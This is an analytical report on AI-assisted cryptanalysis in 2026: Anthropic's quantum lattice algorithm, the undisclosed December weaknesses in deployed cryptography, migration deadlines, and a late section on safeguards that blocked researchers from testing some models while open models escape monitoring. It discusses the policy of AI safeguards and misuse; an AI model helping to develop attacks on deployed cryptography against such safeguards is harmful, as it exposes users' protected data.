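The saving grows with n. Both standards use n = 256, and the smallest version of ML-KEM has a two-by-two table of public polynomials. That table holds 1,024 random numbers, while an unstructured table of the same dimension would hold 262,144. FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme from the same NIST competition, has public keys of at least 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 for the smallest version of ML-KEM. Computers can also multiply the polynomials in structured schemes very quickly. *Theoretical lattice speedups show why agility matters* (O’Shei, 2026) attributes the adoption of structured lattices to these compact keys and fast operations.

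The module's rank, k, is the number of polynomials in the secret. The smallest version of ML-KEM has k = 2, and the stronger versions have k = 3 and k = 4, all with n = 256.

Cryptographers have worried for years that an attacker might be able to exploit the repeated coefficients. In practice, the repetition had made little difference. Ryan writes that the most practical attacks on lattice schemes essentially treat the lattice as unstructured.

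### What the four papers contain

Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. The main paper's title became public before the paper did. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a hash of the title so he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then used two language models, Gemini and Fable, to guess titles until one matched the hash. Scott Aaronson told the story on his blog, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

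The main result of the published version, *Galactic quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral and module lattices*, is that a quantum computer can solve certain module-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. These problems include some versions of Module-LWE and of Ring-LWE, its special case with k = 1. The speed-up comes from the polynomial structure, so it doesn't carry over to unstructured lattices.

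The other three papers strengthen the theory behind cryptography on unstructured lattices. Anthropic also said it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls this "meaningful evidence" that unstructured schemes can resist quantum computers. The group has 21 members, all cryptographers from universities and industry, and Anthropic had briefed several of them. The strength of the evidence from failed attacks depends on how hard the models tried. In the AES project, the first runs found nothing largely because the model assumed there was nothing to find. The review group asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

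Anthropic released the four papers with a formalisation in Lean, so a computer has checked the formal theorems. This goes further than the Lean proof for the AES attack, which covered one component. As with that proof, readers still have to check that the formal theorems match the claims in the prose.

The computer scientist Richard DeMillo raises this problem in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). He writes that formal correctness doesn't establish "equivalence to every published claim", and links to a file in Anthropic's release about differences between the two. His other objection matters more to users of the standards. Even if the formal theorems matched the papers perfectly, they would prove only how the algorithm's resource requirements grow, and a better growth rate doesn't make an attack practical.

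### Quasi-polynomial time

An algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time if its number of steps grows roughly as

2^(a·(log₂ n)^c),

where a and c are fixed numbers. If c is 1, this is just n^a, which is polynomial. If c is larger, the cost grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. For a fixed rank, Anthropic's algorithm has c = 2.

At large enough sizes, a quasi-polynomial attack takes fewer steps than any exponential-time attack, but those sizes may be larger than anyone would use. In an invented example, an old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³).

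| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^512 |
| 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^1,000 |
| 8,192 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,197 |
| 16,384 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,744 |
| 32,768 | 2^8,192 | 2^3,375 |

At n = 1,024, the new attack takes 2^744 times as many steps as the old one, so it does not reduce the security of keys of that size. It becomes faster than the old attack at about n = 9,100.

The new attack changes how security scales at very large sizes. Doubling n from 16,384 to 32,768 doubles the old attack's exponent but raises the new one's by only 23%. Longer keys would still improve security, but by much less than the schemes' designers had expected.

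### Rank and degree

The running time of Anthropic's algorithm also depends on the rank k. The review group gives it as n^(poly(k)·log n), leaving out smaller factors, where poly(k) is a polynomial in k, so a higher rank makes the attack much slower. In the post that Tsai quotes, Aaronson calls this the most important new information in the paper. He thinks the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve the algorithm's dependence on rank.

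ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by raising k and leaving n at 256. The attack gains its advantage as n grows, so it has little bearing on moving from a smaller version of these standards to a larger one.

Falcon, which NIST is standardising as FN-DSA, is more exposed in this respect because the stronger of its two versions raises n from 512 to 1,024. Ryan lists it with ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the schemes whose security analysis the result could affect. But even 1,024 is far below the degrees at which the algorithm would be useful.

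### The cost at standard sizes

The review group used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need. It concluded that, even on assumptions that favour the attacker, 2^1,000 quantum operations (the 302-digit number that Otto mentions) would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

Kyber's documentation, by comparison, estimated that the best attack on its smallest version would take about 2^151 operations on an ordinary computer, where each operation requires far fewer resources. Even guessing the key would be more efficient than the quantum algorithm, because ML-KEM produces a 256-bit key and trying every possible key takes 2^256 attempts.

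Ferry (2026) points out in *Post-Quantum Cryptography After Anthropic and the NSA* that a single step of the attack needs about 2^840 copies of a quantum state, while the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it is faster than its rivals only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

Anthropic's lattice algorithm takes more work than the earlier attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so it isn't even a theoretical attack on the standards in the usual sense. Nobody can run the seven-round AES attack either, but it takes less work than the best earlier one. The lattice algorithm is important for what it shows about the underlying problem.

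### What the reviewers expect

Reviewers agree that current keys are safe. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) notes that the attacks would take longer than the life of the galaxy and need quantum computers that don't exist. Ryan says the result does not yet break the standards and recommends no immediate action.

Some news reports described the result as cracking advanced encryption, and DeMillo criticises them for it. Other outlets published corrections, such as Page's (2026) *No, Anthropic didn't break encryption. Here's why cryptographers are still worried*. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, also sees no immediate threat but argues against dismissing the breakthrough.

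Cryptographers made both points on the day of the release. In *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, Constantin (2026) reports Kobeissi's assessment and also quotes the view of Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT that the work won't threaten today's encryption. The two views are compatible because a result can change lattice theory without putting anyone's data at risk.

Predictions about later attacks differ more. Anthropic tested its method and concluded that the method couldn't become a practical threat. The review group thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements "in the near future" and leaves open whether they will make the standards easier to break. Ryan wants cryptographers to reassess how strong the standards' keys are, and he expects this to take weeks or months.

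Anthropic's conclusion applies to the method its models found, and other people may find a better one. The company also said that the work had lowered its "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, although it still counts them among "the strongest public key algorithms available." This assessment seems fair. Before November, defenders of structured lattices could say that nobody knew how to gain much from the structure in Module-LWE. Now they have to argue that the gain will never extend to the sizes in use. That is probably true of this algorithm, but it is harder to show for all future algorithms.

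### Related attacks on lattices

Other researchers have been working on similar quantum algorithms. Wen and Zheng (2026), in *Module Learning With Errors and Structured Extrapolated Dihedral Cosets*, proved that Module-LWE is as hard as a structured version of the dihedral coset problem. In the simplest form of that problem, each sample is a quantum state that combines two numbers a fixed secret distance apart. Measuring the state reveals one of the numbers and destroys the other, so an algorithm must combine many samples to find the distance.

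*Cyclotomic Cosets* (September 2026) gives a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for a problem over polynomials that is related to LWE. The algorithm doesn't affect the security of LWE because it needs more samples than an attacker can produce from LWE equations.

*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (November 2026) covers another version, in which the modulus is smooth, meaning it has only small prime factors. ML-KEM's modulus is the prime 3,329, so it isn't smooth.

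*A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) presented another algorithm, which would have been much more damaging had it worked. It would have solved LWE in polynomial time, threatening unstructured lattices too, but the claim did not hold up. The title of fprox's article about it, *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, now ends with "(update: No!)".

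There has also been progress without quantum computers. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives an algorithm for problems like ML-KEM's whose running time grows roughly as

2^(N / (2 ln ln N)),

where N is the total number of coefficients in the secret. This is slower than exponential growth, but only just. The divisor ln ln N is about 1.8 when N is 512, as in the smallest version of ML-KEM, and reaches only 2.6 when N is a million. The formula also omits terms that could make a large difference at ordinary sizes, so it doesn't give the cost of breaking a real key.

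The review group mentions recent attacks with this kind of growth on structured lattices. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that every algorithm for a standard logic problem takes exponential time. The group treats the attacks as separate from Anthropic's result.

### First step or isolated result?

Anthropic's paper is therefore one of a series of results about how the work needed to attack lattices grows with their size. None of them has made the standards easier to break at the sizes in use. By contrast, each new attack on SHA-1 and Rainbow reduced the work needed to break them at full size.

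HAWK is a closer precedent for a gradual weakening, since van Gent and Pulles's theoretical result did not weaken it until a model found the missing symmetry a year later. But the gap between theory and a practical attack is far larger for ML-KEM. Theoretical results can also have no practical effect. For example, the November proof about the speed of factoring left recommended RSA key lengths unchanged.

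The clearest sign of danger would be a version of the attack whose running time grows more slowly with rank. When n is 256, (log₂ n)² is 64. If the attack takes more than 2^1,000 operations, the rank and the other factors must together multiply the 64 in the exponent by more than 15. That multiplier would have to fall to about 2.2 for the attack to take 2^143 operations, NIST's target for the lowest security level. This rough calculation shows how much of the running time comes from factors that "quasi-polynomial" leaves out.

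Cryptanalysts can also track the computation required at n = 256 and k = 2 from one paper to the next. A drop from 2^1,000 to 2^500 would put nobody at risk, but several drops of that size would suggest a trend. The result will look more isolated if later papers improve only the growth rate, or if someone proves that every algorithm of this type must become much slower as the rank rises.

An attack that used the structure to speed up existing methods would be more urgent. Those methods need about 2^151 operations to break the smallest version of ML-KEM, so even a modest improvement could take it below NIST's target. Such an attack might also run on ordinary computers. Anthropic looked for better attacks on ordinary computers and found none, which is somewhat reassuring.

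Experiments will probably help less than they did with SHA-1, where cryptanalysts could run their attacks on reduced versions. Nobody has a quantum computer large enough for a comparable test on lattices, so most of the evidence will come from proofs and cost estimates.

None of the earlier breaks came from gradually refining an attack that started above 2^1,000 operations. If ML-KEM is broken, the cause is more likely to be a new idea, as with SIKE, and the number of operations Anthropic's algorithm now needs is little protection against that. With AI models also searching for improvements, a year without a faster attack at standard sizes would be stronger evidence that ML-KEM is secure than such a year used to be, provided that AI companies also publish their failed attempts.

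## The undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026

Anthropic's lattice papers, published on 30 November, included proofs that anyone could check. Two days later, US government agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but gave almost no details. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that the findings were theirs, but neither the companies nor the agencies named the affected algorithms.

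### The official statements

On Wednesday 2 December, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement on the NSA's website that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography currently in use. SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The agencies didn't name the companies or say how many discoveries there were.

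On the same day, the NSA published its own notice telling owners, operators and suppliers of "national security systems" to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes these systems as the government's most sensitive classified and military networks. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the government's call that day. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

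On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed the discovery to the Financial Times, saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The NCSC, which the NSA had briefed, said that the discovery concerned algorithms currently in use and was separate from the lattice papers.

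NIST (2026) also said on 3 December that it had assessed "the recent research results reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. But Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this appears to refer to the published lattice papers. NIST's confidence therefore can't be taken as a judgment of the undisclosed findings.

Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that these findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, because the standards rely on different mathematics. The US agencies only implied this by telling people to move to those standards.

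### What the companies disclosed and withheld

In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government, whose announcement of 2 December referred to these discoveries. They also said that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and aren't an immediate threat to the public.

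The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed." That is true of every design flaw, so the phrase is less alarming than it sounds. It mainly rules out an implementation flaw.

The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and they have restricted access to the findings. They didn't quantify the resources an attack would need or say what an attacker would gain. Outsiders can't tell whether either company's attack is practical or theoretical, or whether it recovers keys, forges signatures or does something weaker.

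The statement also leaves unclear whether the companies found the same weakness. The companies and the US agencies used the plural, while Whitehouse spoke of "a discovery". If both companies found the same weakness, each result supports the other, and a third group could probably find it too. If they found different ones, there is more to repair and less independent confirmation of each.

It is also unclear how much of the work the models did. The Associated Press report *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (ABC News, 2026) credits the models with the discoveries, but the companies wrote only that researchers made the discoveries while testing models. For HAWK and AES, Anthropic described how long the models worked and what people told them to do. Without a similar account of the December findings, readers can infer little from them about how much expert help a model now needs.

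### "Significant" but not "immediate"

Official descriptions of the threat differ. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes both the NSA's notice and The Register's account of the British position.

| Source | Date | Description of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| NSA notice | 2 December | "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" |
| Three US agencies | 2 December | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" |
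| NCSC | 3 December | "no immediate threat" |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 5 December | Not "an immediate threat to the public" |

The NSA signed both of the 2 December texts. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile them, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). But the two descriptions are compatible, because a threat can be large without being imminent.

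The NSA's notice, reproduced in Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, calls the AI findings a significant threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing". Some reports left that phrase out, which made the findings sound like the only significant threat.

The audiences differ too. The NSA wrote for people who protect classified information, some of which has to stay secret for decades. It warned them that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. For these readers, a weakness that nobody can exploit yet is a reason to act now. They also run equipment whose built-in signature checks may be difficult or impossible to update, so the algorithm in a device they buy today may stay in use for the life of the device.

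Read strictly, "immediate and widespread" allows for a threat that is immediate but limited. The companies' phrase, unlike the British one, covers only the public. None of the texts contains a number, and the differences in wording are weak evidence because the texts had different authors and purposes.

The urgency of the advice is also weak evidence of how significant the discoveries were. The US government already wanted a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and President Trump had signed an executive order calling for one in June, so the agencies might have given much the same advice after a modest theoretical result.

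### What the press added

On 3 December the Financial Times reported that private breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning, two days before the companies confirmed it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) also relays the newspaper's finding that RSA with 2,048-bit keys (RSA-2048) was not broken. That contradicted a rumour spreading online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA. The article doesn't identify what the companies found.

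Axios went further on 6 December, when *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not "cracked encryption", VandeHei wrote, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

This claim is hard to assess because VandeHei doesn't name the people he spoke to, or say which encryption he means or how much computing power is "enough". Anyone with enough computing power could break AES by trying every key, so the report is significant only if the companies mean an amount that they or a government could afford. It also describes what the companies expect to be able to do, whereas the joint statement is about weaknesses they have already found.

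Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, added to the uncertainty by writing that his company had been told of "something" and that it was "a big deal". According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), he then walked this back and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. By Saturday afternoon, bitcoin, which relies on digital signatures, had fallen more than 25% from Tuesday's close, according to The Rupture Brief.

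### The reported pause

Several news organisations reported that the companies had stopped some of their cryptography research. The Information wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had recently paused work that might lead to breakthroughs. On 3 December The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for a pause. According to Faisal's summary, the agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.

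VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but attributed it to the Trump administration and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. He said the private discussions went back to the summer. He wrote that one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work and use it to make its own progress.

Reuters gave the most detailed account. In Geo News' version, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had effectively stopped in November. One of the two said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

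If the October date is right, the pause can't have covered everything, because Anthropic was circulating drafts of its lattice papers in mid-November. Anthropic may have finished the research before October, or the pause may have applied only to attacks on cryptography now in use. Google's results on 1,024-bit RSA keys also came out in November, so publication dates don't reliably show when the research stopped.

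The NSA didn't respond when Reuters asked for comment, but it later publicly disputed reports that it had asked AI companies to pause this research, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 8 December 2026).

The companies haven't settled the matter. OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement, which doesn't mention a pause, and Anthropic and Google didn't respond. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest in a podcast released on 6 December, when he said that "who sees what when" was the kind of decision the government was right to make. This suggests that officials have considerable influence over the research, but he didn't confirm that they had asked anyone to stop.

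The evidence for a request is fairly strong, because several newsrooms reported one and their accounts broadly agree. It isn't conclusive, because they all relied on unnamed sources and may have shared some of them. Constantin (2026) writes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that The Next Web had not independently verified the Reuters report.

If the companies have done little of this work since October, a lack of new attacks from them is weak evidence that the remaining algorithms are sound.

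### What outsiders can conclude

Outsiders have good reason to believe that at least one weakness exists. Two competing companies endorsed the claim, and a senior British official called the discovery valid. The companies also brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography by several years, an expense they would be unlikely to take on to support an exaggeration.

These confirmations are less independent than they look. The companies informed the US government, and the NSA briefed the NCSC. Nobody has said publicly who checked the mathematics, or whether British cryptographers examined it themselves. AI companies also benefit from appearing to have powerful models, and Anthropic had listed its shares only on 19 November. Still, a false claim would badly damage the companies once the details came out, and they confirmed their role only after the Financial Times reported it.

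How serious the weaknesses are is much less certain. For the earlier results, other people could test what the discoverers said:

| Result | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| HAWK | A program that recovers keys for the challenge version |
| Seven-round AES | A paper, code and tests of the attack's parts |
| RSA-896 | Two primes that anyone can multiply |
| Lattice algorithm | Papers and computer-checked proofs |
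| December weaknesses | Official statements only |

This checking often changed the assessment of a result. It made the AES gain look much smaller, and it overturned the claimed polynomial-time attack on HAWK within days. An outsider who had seen only that attack's main conclusion could not have found the error.

Only people with access to the December findings can make such corrections. As Soghoian understands it, they have agreed to secrecy, and anyone who speaks publicly risks losing access to further information. Academic cryptographers have largely stayed silent about the private findings, either for this reason or because they know no more than anyone else.

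In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts say there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. That is correct as far as the public evidence goes, but a lack of public evidence is less reassuring than usual when the people who would have it are deliberately withholding it.

Researchers can sometimes prove a result without revealing the method, as Eric Lu did when he posted a factor of RSA-260 before explaining how he had found it. Either company could demonstrate a practical attack this way, but doing so would identify the affected algorithm. A theoretical attack takes too much work to demonstrate. The absence of a demonstration therefore doesn't show which kind of attack the companies have.

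No one can yet use the findings to measure the time between a scheme's proposal and its break, because the algorithm's age, the date of discovery and the resources the attack requires are all missing. The companies also can't know that they were the first to find the weaknesses. Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of them. In the case of MD5, attackers were using a secret method before researchers noticed.

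The new design flaws that models found in CryptanalysisBench were mostly in schemes that NIST had dropped. The December findings extend the range of targets to cryptography that protects the internet, though a widely used algorithm hasn't necessarily been closely studied.

The companies could make the dates checkable later without revealing anything now. Each could write up its findings, add a long random number, and publish a hash of the whole document. Once a company released its document, anyone could confirm that the document had existed on the day the hash appeared. Without the random number, someone might guess the text and check the guess against the hash, as happened with the hashed title of Anthropic's lattice paper. The joint statement contains no such hash.

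## Defence, misuse and access to the models

Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models on cryptography to learn what the models can do before releasing them and to give defenders time to act. That time is most useful when a scheme is not yet in use. Fluri and colleagues point out that even moderately capable models could run many attacks on candidate standards before anyone deploys them. A model that matched human experts at attacking deployed standards would be "a serious offensive capability", because people can't quickly repair the systems that depend on those standards.

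### How long a repair takes

HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme within a day of Anthropic's announcement, and no user had to change anything. If a model had found the same attack ten years after HAWK became a standard, the attack would have weakened every product that used the scheme.

A bug in a software library takes more work to fix, because all the library's users have to install the corrected version. But the algorithm stays the same, so corrected programs can still communicate with old ones. The correction can also be tiny, as with the DRS scheme, where a single character missing from the code let anyone forge signatures.

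Replacing a deployed primitive is much harder. Someone has to choose and standardise a new one, suppliers have to build it into their products, and both ends of a connection have to support it.

| What is flawed | Who has to act | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate scheme | Its designers | About 17 hours for HAWK |
| Software library | Its developers, then every user | As long as users take to install the correction |
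| Deployed primitive | Standards bodies, suppliers and users | 23 years from Triple DES to AES |

Some of these steps have to happen in order. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) gives the example of certificates, which computers use to prove their identity. An organisation can't issue new ones until it has set up the authority that signs them. US agencies also need certified products, and only 16 post-quantum implementations had the required certification in September.

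### Reading old messages later

When a browser connects to a website, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a fresh key, then encrypt the traffic with a symmetric cipher such as AES. Anyone on the network can record the exchange, including the public values used to agree on the key. If that person later learns how to break the public-key scheme, they can calculate the key from the recording and decrypt the traffic without breaking AES.

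Switching to a better scheme protects only data sent after the switch. If a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years and the hospital needs five years to switch, the last record it sends under the old scheme must stay secret until 25 years from now. A break at any time before then exposes some records that must still be secret.

Signatures are less urgent in this respect, because someone who learns to forge a signature in 2040 can't use it to enter a conversation that ended in 2030. The main exception is a device that uses a built-in algorithm to check the signatures on its own software. In its December notice, the NSA warns that buyers who ignore this problem may later have to replace the hardware.

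### Preparing for a break

Designers can now ask a model to attack a scheme before they submit it. In CryptanalysisBench, models took less than two hours to find the flaws in SpoC and KINDI, two schemes that had been public for seven and nine years. The designers could probably have repaired both schemes before publication, in KINDI's case by including the standard re-encryption check.

Models can help check the program too. Saarinen and three PhD students used them to implement three new schemes, each in readable Python that closely followed the paper and again in fast Rust, and then checked that both versions gave the same results. This comparison should catch many bugs like the ten in CryptanalysisBench where the designers' code departed from the specification. Saarinen also expects conferences to start requiring machine-checkable proofs when a proof is a paper's main contribution. KINDI's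 designers could not have produced one, because the statement they relied on was false.

A model's failure to find a flaw is weaker evidence. The model may have stopped too early, as Mythos Preview first did with AES, and an attacker can try again whenever a better model comes out. A designer who reports a failed attack should therefore name the model and say how long it ran.

Larger security margins help schemes withstand better attacks. If an attack halves the exponent, as Anthropic's roughly did for HAWK, a scheme that started with 256 bits of security still has 128. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, recommends choosing key sizes that can withstand improvements due to AI. The Cryptography Incident Review Group advises users of NIST's standards to choose the highest security level that each application can support. For ML-KEM, this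 means a public key of 1,568 bytes instead of 800, which is a small increase for most web connections.

Designers often resist larger security margins because they compete on efficiency. HAWK became hard to justify once it needed larger keys. A margin also doesn't help against an attack as efficient as the one on SIKE, which broke even the largest keys.

A hybrid can protect against that kind of collapse. The two computers agree on two separate secrets, using schemes based on different mathematics, and hash both secrets together to make the key. An attacker who breaks one scheme doesn't know the other secret, so they can't calculate the key. For signatures, the sender signs with both schemes and the recipient accepts the message only if both signatures are valid. Traffic protected by a hybrid of SIKE and an older method would have stayed as secure as the older method after SIKE was broken.

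The review group encourages such hybrids. The different foundations matter because one new idea could break two lattice schemes at once. The disadvantages are longer messages, extra computation and a second program that may contain bugs.

Cryptographic agility makes it easier to replace a broken scheme, but an organisation first has to know which algorithms it uses and where. In the US, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has until March 2027 to publish guidance on a "cryptographic bill of materials", a list of a product's cryptography that software can check automatically. The NSA advises buying systems with spare memory and processing power, since the next algorithm may need more of both.

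Agility also creates a risk. If two computers can negotiate which algorithm to use, an attacker may be able to push them towards the weakest one they both still accept. Organisations therefore have to switch off old algorithms as well as add new ones.

Users also need alternative schemes to switch to. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on structured lattices, so a serious attack on those lattices could affect both. The review group strongly recommends that NIST and other bodies standardise more public-key schemes with diverse designs, "even at some cost in efficiency."

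### Migration dates

The US government set its main deadlines before the December announcement. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), which cites quantum computers and adversaries who may be storing encrypted data now as its reasons. Two days later, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) instructed federal agencies to carry out the order.

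The order covers the agencies' most important systems, except national security systems, which follow the NSA's rules. Agencies must switch to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Switching key agreement first makes sense if stored data is the main worry.

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the federal deadline was previously 2035. It also gives the NSA's purchasing deadline and Google's target for its own systems.

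| Deadline | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Buyers for national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems, with critical ones earlier |
| End of 2027 | NIST | A trial migration of some of its systems |
| 2029 | Google | Its own systems |
| End of 2030 | Federal agencies | Key agreement in their most important systems |
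| End of 2030 | Federal contractors | NIST's standards, under a planned rule |
| End of 2031 | Federal agencies | Signatures in their most important systems |

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching to post-quantum cryptography several years later. Both have skilled engineers and control much of their own software, so a hospital or a power company probably can't match their schedule. In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, eight companies backed the government's call and offered to help other organisations switch, but they gave no dates.

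The NSA's December advisory tells operators to list their public-key algorithms and modernise the systems that issue certificates. It also tells them to move to TLS 1.3, the latest version of the protocol that secures web connections, and decide what to do about equipment they can't update. The R Street Institute notes that this work will take months or years, which seems at odds with the NSA's word "immediately". The institute recommends that operators start immediately but not try to finish immediately, which would cause outages.

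British advice is similar. Otto quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, who wants organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster but recommends "a measured approach" for most users.

The review group advises against waiting for better standards in response to Anthropic's lattice algorithm, because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break the older schemes than to run the new attack on ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

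### What counts as misuse

Researchers and engineers carried out the published AI-assisted attacks on HAWK, reduced AES, RSA numbers and McEliece keys. They attacked a candidate scheme, a weakened cipher and public challenges, so nobody lost any data. None of these attacks involved a criminal using AI to break a sound primitive.

Such a case could exist without being public, because anyone who can read encrypted traffic has a strong reason to keep that secret. The MD5 attack behind Flame existed before it was publicly known.

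People also tend to confuse broken primitives with other security failures. An attacker may instead exploit a bug in cryptographic software, and CryptanalysisBench showed that models are good at finding such bugs. Saarinen says that by around mid-2025 respected security professionals were admitting that the best models found vulnerabilities better than they did.

An intruder may avoid the cryptography by stealing a password, or by copying files from a computer that has already decrypted them. If a correct program whose key had stayed secret would have resisted the attack, the primitive isn't broken. Goldwasser mentions a recent wave of cyberattacks among the reasons people doubt the mathematics of cryptography, but she concludes that the public evidence doesn't show the mathematics crumbling.

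Most criminals have little reason to attack the mathematics. Mythos Preview's work on HAWK cost about $100,000, with no guarantee of success, and the resulting attack is still impractical at the sizes the designers proposed. Factoring a 1,024-bit RSA key might cost $28 million. Exploiting a software bug or stealing a password is usually much cheaper. Governments have bigger budgets and more interest in old messages, so they are more likely to be the first to exploit a broken primitive.

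### Who can use the models

When Fluri and colleagues tried to test GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the models' safeguards blocked the work. They could test Mythos 5 only because they were collaborating with researchers at Anthropic. But anyone can download GLM-5.2, which broke 65% of the Tier 1 schemes. People can run it on their own computers, where its developer can't monitor their requests or withdraw their access.

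This may understate how useful the safeguards are. Attacks on nearly all the Tier 1 schemes were already public, and GLM-5.2 broke none that the other models had missed. Mythos 5 was much better at the harder tasks. Restricting the strongest models may therefore keep the most dangerous abilities away from most people while open models are behind. MiniMax's November results suggest that other companies are catching up, although it had not released the model it used.

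The safeguards are also uneven. Luo found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a national standard, with help from GPT-5.6 in the same month that Fluri and colleagues reported being unable to test the model. Luo may have had a different kind of access, or the safeguards may have applied differently to the two projects.

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI promised more safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on "widely used cryptography." They also said they had tightened security around their most capable models. They did not explain how the safeguards would recognise a dangerous request.

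If the safeguards cover only widely used cryptography, designers should still be able to test new schemes, but the two are hard to separate. Some newer ciphers, such as AEGIS-128L, use AES rounds, and cryptanalysts routinely attack reduced versions of AES to learn how strong the full cipher is. A designer of a new lattice scheme has to study the best attacks on its underlying problem, which ML-KEM may also rely on.

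Broad safeguards would block useful defensive work. Saarinen disproved the claimed polynomial-time attack on HAWK by having two commercial models build it. If both had refused, the mistake might have taken much longer to find. He also has models from different companies check each other, which is possible only if more than one company allows this work.

Restricted access also makes it harder to check the companies' claims about their own models. A team without collaborators at Anthropic might have had no access to Mythos 5.

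The companies could make exceptions for approved cryptographers. This would probably favour people at well-known institutions, and a few companies would decide who may use the best tools to examine everyone's cryptography. A newcomer could be refused access, even though the researcher who ran the HAWK project was not a lattice expert.

### What to publish, and when

Researchers who find a software bug usually tell the developers privately, wait for a fix and then publish. Anthropic did much the same with HAWK, whose designers had at least four weeks to respond. This approach works less well for a deployed primitive, because replacing it may take years and someone else may find the weakness in the meantime.

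Anthropic gave independent cryptographers two weeks to study the drafts of its lattice papers. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, describes the rumours that followed. *Nature* published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's website then appeared, listing respected cryptographers and promising a statement. The group existed to give calm advice, but people took its sudden appearance as a sign of disaster.

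Knodel argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. That advice was easy to follow for the lattice papers, because the full results were only days away, but nobody has given a date for publishing the December findings.
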